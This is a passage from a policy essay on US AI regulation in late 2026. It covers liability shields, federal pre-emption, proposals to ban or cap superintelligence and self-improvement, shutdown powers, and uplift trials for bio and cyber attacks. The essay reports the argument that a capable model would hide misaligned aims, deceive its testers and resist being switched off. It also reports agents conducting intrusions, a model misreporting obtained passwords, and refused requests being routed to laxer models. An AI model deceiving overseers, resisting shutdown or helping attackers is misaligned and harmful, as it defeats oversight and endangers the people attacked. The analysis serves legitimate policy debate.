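Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI with other basic services. A person who loses money to a telephone swindler cannot sue the telephone company, and people can misuse intelligence in even more ways than telephones. The comparison is only partly convincing, because telephone companies do not listen to calls and block the criminal ones. AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Ball says they should also monitor for illicit use.

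#### Would the overseers compete on leniency?

Developers would pick their own overseer, so an overseer could attract clients by being lenient. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

Ball's answer is to penalise all of a careless overseer's clients together. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient overseer, and B's model then causes a major disaster that proper oversight would have prevented. The commission could revoke the overseer's licence, and A would lose its immunity along with B, even if A did nothing wrong. A therefore has a reason to avoid lenient overseers. The rating agencies' other clients faced no such penalty. Ball also suggests limiting how many of an overseer's employees come from the industry and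 requiring them to sell any shares in AI companies.

This is a clever safeguard, but the penalty is so severe that the commission may be reluctant to use it. If one body certified every leading developer, revoking its licence would expose the whole American industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants the commission to save it for serious misconduct, so smaller failures might go unpunished. And if developers lose immunity only for harms that occur after the revocation, B would not have to pay for the disaster that ended its protection unless a court found it grossly negligent.

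The bargain also has a weakness when it comes to catastrophes. Immunity from claims over a trillion-dollar disaster is worth little to a company that could never pay them, so developers would join mostly to avoid smaller, more frequent lawsuits. That may be reason enough to join, but the private body would then have to focus on rare disasters while its clients cared more about common harms. Victims of ordinary misuse would also lose their claims against the developer in return for safety they had no part in negotiating. Ball's weaker shield, which would leave victims a chance to prove carelessness in the largest cases, seems better for the public.

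### A light national rule

The third proposal concerns who should write the rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wants regulators to find the cause of a problem before choosing a remedy, and warns that hasty rules could put the United States at a disadvantage in the global race to develop AI. It also notes that many AI risks arise in areas that governments already regulate, and that rules for self-driving cars would make no sense for military drones. But its own example of finding the cause counts against leaving models alone. If a facial-recognition system often misidentifies people of one race, the Institute would rather improve the training data than correct the mistakes one by one, and only whoever trains the system can improve that data.

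The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, focuses on state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londoño (2026) assessed Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI and argued that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. Londoño calls a patchwork of state rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Suppose, for example, that a ten-person company sells software with an AI assistant in all fifty states, and checking each state's law costs $20,000. The $1 million total could close the company, but it would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million.

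The patchwork argument is therefore strongest for laws on the use of AI, which affect businesses of every size. It is weaker for the state frontier laws, which apply mainly to very large developers and closely resemble one another. The argument about China has a similar limit. Requiring approval before each release could delay American developers by months, but publishing a safety framework they have already written takes very little work. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, talk of a race had not clearly slowed AI rulemaking in either country by 2025. They count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024 alone.

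#### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

Federal pre-emption began as an attempt to stop state regulation without replacing it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Trump administration then tried other ways to stop state regulation.

| Measure | What it does or proposes | Where it stands in December 2026 |
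|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Steers federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules | Administration policy, not a statute |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatens some broadband funding | Directs federal agencies but cannot override a state law by itself |
| Legislative recommendations, March 2026 | Ask Congress to override burdensome state laws and to create no new AI regulator | Advice to Congress, without legal force |
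| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years and puts federal duties on large developers | A discussion draft; two of its sponsors introduced the separate FRONTIER Act in July |

The Action Plan supported deregulation and encouraged open-weight models, but it also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour stronger DNA screening. The plan said that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws, but it did not say clearly which laws were prudent.

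The December order went further by using lawsuits and the threat of lost money, although Trump exempted state laws on child safety from the legislation he wanted from Congress. In March the White House recommended that states not regulate AI development or penalise developers for what other people do with their models. This would give developers much of the immunity that Ball proposed, but without the certification and yearly audits he would require in exchange. It would be a bad deal for the public unless Congress imposed its own duties on developers.

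The administration has been inconsistent. In May 2026, officials responded to Anthropic's Mythos model by proposing mandatory vetting of models before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. A month later, Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews instead.

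Two days after that order, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not those on use or deployment. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The draft would also "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the states' attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards.

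PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) observes that the draft leaves most businesses that deploy AI outside its direct scope. The draft would regulate developers nationally and leave uses to the states. This would solve the patchwork problem for developers, the companies best able to afford lawyers, but the ten-person company in the example would still have to check fifty sets of rules about use.

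#### Pre-emption without protection

Opponents fear that Congress will cancel state laws without adequately replacing them. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft bill would turn today's minimum standards into a federal maximum. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected.

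Carson's criticism was a decisive argument against the ten-year moratorium, which offered no federal rule. The draft, by contrast, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, set fines of up to $1 million a day and let the pre-emption lapse after three years. Its duties on frontier risks are stricter than California's. A supporter can reasonably say that Americans in the forty-seven states without a frontier law would gain protection.

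But AI can change a lot in three years. Mythos appeared little more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in software to be low. If another danger appeared as quickly, states could not require developers to address it, and everyone would depend on Congress to act. A better compromise would let states add requirements if a federal agency failed to deal with a newly discovered danger within a fixed time. Developers would still have one main set of rules, and delays in Congress would do less harm.

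Congress has not yet made such a bargain, and the state frontier laws still stand. By mid-September, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

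## The case for stopping or capping the most dangerous development

The fourth position is that governments should restrict the development of AI systems that could permanently escape human control, whatever their developers promise or disclose. If a system did escape, nobody could fine its developer, compensate its victims or pass a better law. Some supporters would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking. Others would slow the research that leads to it, which they call "pacing", to give safety research and politics time to catch up.

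### No second attempt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people who agree on little else, such as Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is very short and does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or how a government would enforce the ban.

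In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a model may end up with aims nobody intended, because developers train it instead of writing down its aims. If the system is weak, developers can notice the problem and retrain it. A system far more capable than its developers would have reason to hide the problem, since retraining would stop it from achieving its aims, and it might defeat any attempt to switch it off. Engineers made aeroplanes safe by studying crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive this kind of failure to study it.

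If they are right, the measures in the other three positions fail. A published safety framework does not help if nobody knows how to make the system safe. A test before release comes too late if the system escapes during training, and a model that can deceive its testers may pass anyway.

The case for restricting development depends partly on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail early, on minor tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour from a system too weak to resist is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Nobody can settle this by experiment without building the stronger system. But the case for restriction does not require certainty, because small risks accumulate. If a government accepted a 2% chance of permanent loss of control with each new generation of models, the chance over ten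 generations would be about 18%.

### Why self-improvement became the focus

In autumn 2026 attention shifted from superintelligence to recursive self-improvement, which might produce it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes the alarm to a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development, followed by similar but less worrying evidence from OpenAI. By some forecasts, AI could be training more powerful successors without human help as soon as summer 2027. The safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These are guesses, but some of the people closest to the work share the concern. In summer 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development,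 according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

Self-improvement matters to lawmakers because of its speed. Suppose human researchers need twelve months to build the next model, and each new model halves the time needed to build its successor. The following generations would take six months, then three, then six weeks, and the endless series would fit into two years. Real progress would not follow this pattern for long, because even the cleverest researcher needs time and chips to run experiments. But even three or four such steps, all inside one company and before any release, could happen faster than a legislature can act.

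A law against self-improvement has to define it, and there is no agreed definition. California's government describes it as a model designing its own successor without human input. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term wherever "AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and finds early signs of it in today's systems. A company could easily avoid the Californian definition by having an engineer click "approve" once a day. OpenAI's definition would cover a programmer who uses an AI assistant to fix a bug in the training software. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks about the cases in between, such as an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results, and doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything in particular. This is a serious objection to a criminal ban and one reason to limit something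 that inspectors can measure instead.

### What a cap could limit

Governments could cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a developer that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, those shares would change to 19% and 51%, and the developer could earn more. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the runaway stage of self-improvement by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable. Companies could also offset a percentage cap by acquiring more chips. Under a 15% cap, a company that used to put 60% of its computing power into research could use as much as before if it had four times as many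 chips.

A government could instead make companies wait before they use a new model to build its successor. A six-month wait would prevent self-improvement from speeding up to a new generation every six weeks. Lorica questions proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because customers' experience may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools. That is true, but the wait would slow the cycle even if nobody learned anything from it.

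The most direct method is to limit capability itself rather than a proxy for it, for example by forbidding models that score above a set level on tests of AI research ability. Such a limit is only as reliable as the tests. Because skills can appear unexpectedly, a developer might discover that a model exceeds the limit only after training it.

All of these limits need inspections to enforce them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports.

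### From the Sanders bill to California

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping federal proposal in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had established rules and a review process. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

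Its definition of superintelligence is much too broad. It includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, the definition might cover chatbots already on sale. The alternative test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely run it in full.

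California has gone further in working out the details. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, citing apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that had hacked other companies. The order gave state agencies two months to recommend changes to the law. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the AI Bill of Rights, was among its expert advisers. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that:

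- the state, rather than the companies, set minimum safety standards;
- independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies prepare verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state have power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

These were only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on them with the legislature from January. On 7 December legislators introduced several bills, including one for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Another, SB 27, would cap research computing and impose a waiting period for new models, starting in April 2027. Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it could also lead to limits on how fast and how far capabilities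 advance.

SB 27 does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but find a large loophole. Models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt, but training methods keep improving, so a new model below that threshold may be better at research than an older one above it. Independent checks of the companies' figures would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap, which could be too late if the forecasts that inspired the bill are right.

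| Proposal | What it would stop or limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced development until federal rules exist | Unveiled in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Representative Ro Khanna) | Models that improve themselves or change their own shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and an agency approves | Announced in September |
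| California report | Self-improvement above a level that the state would set | Recommendation to the legislature |
| California SB 27 | Share of computing power used for research; early use of new models in research | Introduced on 7 December |

According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), Khanna's plan would also require licences for training and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled a safeguard or a kill switch could face criminal charges.

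### Shutdown orders

A shutdown power is weaker than a ban because it lets a company build a dangerous system and applies only when something goes wrong. The shutdown duty in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered training runs and every model derivative the developer controlled. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, notes that developers would also have had to consider the harm a shutdown could do, which matters if a hospital relies on the model. The state laws that followed dropped the duty.

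The idea of a government power to shut down AI systems returned in July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill. It would require large developers to keep the ability to cut off users or shut a system down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic's leaked draft would instead require a court order first.

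California's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). It would be useful against a stubborn company, but less useful against a system that has already copied itself elsewhere or whose behaviour nobody has noticed. According to Newsom's order, some of the hacking by AI agents went undetected for months. People who want a halt conclude that an off switch cannot replace limits on what companies build.

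### If other countries carry on

The most common objection to a halt is that China would continue anyway. Lifland and colleagues answer that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the output of American models, and any technology they stole would be less advanced. Parrack (2026) adds in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

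To estimate that advantage roughly, suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If American companies may use only 15% of theirs for research while Chinese companies use 60%, the Americans still have 1.35 units for research against China's 0.6. But if the American share is split equally among four companies, each has only about 0.34, so a Chinese government that pooled its country's chips would have a larger project than any of them. Parrack considers this possibility, along with the failure of export controls on chips. The United States could probably slow down for some months without losing its lead, if the export controls hold and officials watch China's progress closely.

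A permanent ban is different, because a country that continues will eventually overtake one that has stopped. Sanders and Casar would therefore make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls. MIRI has proposed a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training and track AI chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track them much as they track enriched uranium. Better training methods would weaken such a treaty over time by reducing the number of chips a violator needs.

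### The price of delay

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths. But more than eight billion people are alive, so a year's delay that cut the risk of human extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives on average. By this arithmetic, a short delay is worthwhile if the time is likely to make AI safer. An indefinite delay is not justified on the same basis, because each further year would have to reduce the risk further, and nobody can measure that reduction reliably.

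In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls a full pause a "blunder" if development later resumes from a worse position. That could happen if companies stockpiled chips during the pause and then made one large, poorly understood jump. Leicht is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has settled what this means in practice.

Developers may be able to make AI safer without slowing capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research early on reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under more optimistic assumptions, without delaying new capabilities. The best rule that also cut capability research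 lowered the risk by at most about one more percentage point. This result counts against Larsen and Dean's plan to move many of the chips to customers. But the model assumes that more safety research makes AI safer at a predictable rate, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, and a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be too high to justify going ahead.

### Power for the state

A department that licenses training runs and destroys forbidden systems would have enormous power over an important industry. Officials could punish companies they disliked, or stop private developers while the armed forces continued in secret. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk already excludes lawful federal activity. A ban that did not bind the government's own laboratories could leave one government with the most powerful technology in the world.

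Supporters can reply that, without a ban, a single company might end up in the same position, and voters could not remove it. A cap that applies the same percentage to every large developer also leaves officials less room for favouritism than a licence for each model, and the time limits and hearings in the FRONTIER Act would make abuse harder. SB 27 gives up part of the advantage of a uniform cap, because from July 2027 it would let California's Office of Emergency Services impose other limits on the rate of progress. Legislators could restore some of that advantage by setting the criteria in the statute and making state and military projects follow the same rules.

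## How much AI adds to biological, chemical and cyber attacks

The case for putting duties on developers depends heavily on how much AI adds to the risk of attacks. Researchers have tried to measure this for biological weapons by running experiments with volunteers. For cyberattacks, they also have records of real crimes, and the added risk is clearer. There is little evidence on chemical weapons.

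### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that can use AI models and the internet and one that can use only the internet. Both groups get the same task, and ideally the scorers do not know which group each volunteer was in. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and experience, so if one group does much better, the models are probably the reason.

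Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, or ask only for written work. They often switch off the filters that block dangerous questions, to learn how much a model could help someone who got past them. Ordinary users would usually get less help than these tests show.

Large language models help novices a great deal with biology tasks that require no laboratory work. In the trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet got about 5% of the answers right, while novices who also had the models got more than 17%. The odds of a right answer were about four times as high with the models (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments, average scores were 28% with models and 5% without. The models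 made no clear difference on another test, which required long answers about virology.

Models also do well on such questions on their own. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude's score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from below that of leading experts to comfortably above it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

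Anthropic has also run its own uplift trials. In one, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which biodefence specialists then marked. People who could use the Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with the internet alone, and their plans had far fewer errors that would have ruined the attempt. A 2023 experiment of similar design had found no significant difference, which suggests that the models had improved. Writing a good plan doesn't show that someone can carry it out, however, and a small laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, found no uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect, so it is weak evidence either way.

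### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) provide the best public evidence in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with hardly any laboratory experience, a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The volunteers worked through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy that does not cause disease. They had to work out the methods for themselves. Seventy-seven could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

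Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person does not show whether the models helped or hindered novices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

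The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a three in four chance of detecting a tripling. Campaigners who cite the trial as proof that AI does not help would-be bioterrorists are overstating its findings.

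There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people kept human cells growing, against 55% in the other group, and they got there about six days sooner on average. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate is still the most informative number available, and it makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

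### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

Written tests and laboratory trials disagree partly because few novices succeed in the laboratory, so a trial can miss a real effect of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of novices can work out a correct plan from the internet and 80% can with a model's help, but only one in ten of those with a correct plan has the manual skill to carry it out. On a written test, AI would double the success rate. In a laboratory trial with 75 people per group, three would succeed without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

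Novices also use models badly. They may follow bad advice for a week because, unlike experts, they don't notice when an answer is wrong or know what to ask next. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. It is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from a paragraph. Written tests also tend to be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, points out that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments.

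Biologists call know-how that people pick up by doing the work "tacit knowledge", and many have regarded the lack of it as a barrier to amateur bioterrorism. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, doubt that this lack explains the trial's result. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them finished the task, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main problem. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used a combination and a method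 that could have worked. The 12 who finished were 41% of those 29, about twice the success rate that the original count implied.

The 29 may have been the more capable volunteers, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed in the lab anyway. But the researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial's reassuring result may therefore already be out of date, much as the 2024 finding of low marginal risk in software became outdated within about two years.

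*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak form of security. The trial gives some support to both sides. About 94% of the volunteers failed, even though they were given a laboratory and materials and the tasks were simpler than a real project. But five people with little experience and no AI succeeded within eight weeks.

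### Safeguards without proof of danger

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters that check conversations in real time and block certain help with biological and other weapons. Its models had improved so much on its tests that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards that year for the same reason.

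Failing to rule out a danger is a much weaker finding than demonstrating one, but it can justify a cheap precaution. Suppose filters cost a company and its customers $50 million a year, mostly because they block some legitimate research, and a pandemic would do $1 trillion of damage. The filters are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than 1 in 20,000. No uplift trial could detect a change that small, so a company should not wait for statistical proof before using them.

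The volunteers in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4 without its filters, but it did not clearly help them. The danger from novices in 2025 was probably smaller than the companies had feared. But the precaution was reasonable given what they knew, and later models have strengthened the case for it. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance, and it has restricted a wide range of biological questions on its newest models.

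### The suspicious cases of 2026

The same publication, from September 2026, describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One group wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Another case involved a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, and another a grant application on how pox viruses resist the immune system. The other two concerned venoms and toxins. In all five, users had got around the company's ban on access from their countries.

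The safeguards blocked the chikungunya application, but the operator of the platform behind it later routed refused requests to other companies' more permissive models. They limited the bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly gave clerical help. They allowed the pox application because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, and Claude wrote all of it in about an hour. They barely hindered the toxin research, because the filters are meant to keep novices away from known weapons and these researchers were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for users it has vetted.

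None of this shows that anybody was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it is impossible to tell whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. The scientists may have hidden their location simply because they wanted the best tools for their careers. If Governor Newsom's order was referring to these cases when it cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI, its wording went beyond the published evidence.

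The clearest attempts to make weapons involved conventional ones. According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for missiles and test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed. California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover this kind of help, because a guided rocket is not a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and people were directing the work.

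The cases cannot measure marginal risk, because nobody knows how far the same scientists would have got without Claude. They do suggest that the trials, whose volunteers were novices, focused on the wrong people or on too narrow a group. A trained virologist can recognise a wrong answer and already has the manual skill, so a model might save an expert months of work even if it does little for a student.

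### Chemical weapons

For chemistry, the best-known evidence is still the narrow drug-discovery program that proposed some 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. But it produced only a list. Somebody would still have to make the substance without poisoning themselves, and governments already control many of the ingredients. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money, and the attack killed a little over a dozen people. A model might help a group like that avoid its mistakes, but we can only guess how much. A chemical attack does not spread from person to person, so the worst case is smaller than for a virus.

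Scientists disagree about whether any of this calls for new rules. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article about AI and biological weapons in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few think existing measures are enough.

### Cyberattacks run by AI

Evidence about cyberattacks is easier to get, because real attacks happen every day and a model can break into a simulated company without hurting anyone.

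In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used Claude to run a spying campaign. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents mapped the victims' systems, exploited weaknesses, moved through the networks and analysed what they found. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The campaign succeeded against only a few of its about thirty targets, partly because the passwords Claude claimed to have obtained sometimes did not work.

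By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every type of attacker it investigated had adopted this method, from government spies to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but in most cases AI carried out or coordinated the attack. One criminal used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, so they show what attackers can do with AI but not how often they do it.

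The potential harm from AI-assisted cyber attacks grew in April 2026 with Claude Mythos. It found thousands of serious software flaws and was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated small company built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, including companies that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic says that it found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or its sister model Fable up to August. The restrictions and safeguards are probably part of the reason, but weaker models were enough for the criminals in Anthropic's case studies.

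The first simulated company had weak defences. AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, a corporate network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

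Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be high. But AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to break into. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do, but less so of what criminals can do with the version on sale.

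### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

Real attacks have increased as well. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were using software that security professionals had developed to test their clients' defences by letting AI agents probe a network. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. *Double Trouble*, a Nippon.com article from November 2026, reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is at least a sevenfold increase in the daily rate. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but it is impossible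 to tell how many from a count of breaches.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. People who oppose regulating models can reasonably cite this, because if a company left an old flaw unrepaired for two years, the cheapest remedy is to repair it.

But AI can add to the danger even when an attack is not novel, by making known methods less expensive and putting them within reach of amateurs. Suppose that breaking into a dental practice's computers takes a skilled criminal a week and earns $1,000. Few would bother. If software can do it overnight for $50, the practice becomes worth robbing, along with thousands of others like it. Those break-ins would all use familiar weaknesses, but most would not have happened without AI. Anthropic's cases suggest the same effect,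 since individuals were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

The NCSC's verdict also covers only one autumn's attacks. The tools it saw were noisy and easy to detect, and it warned that future ones might not be. A week later, when AISI announced its result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The two statements are compatible, because the November one described what criminals were doing with cheap tools and the December one described what the best models could do.

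### Why defenders gain too

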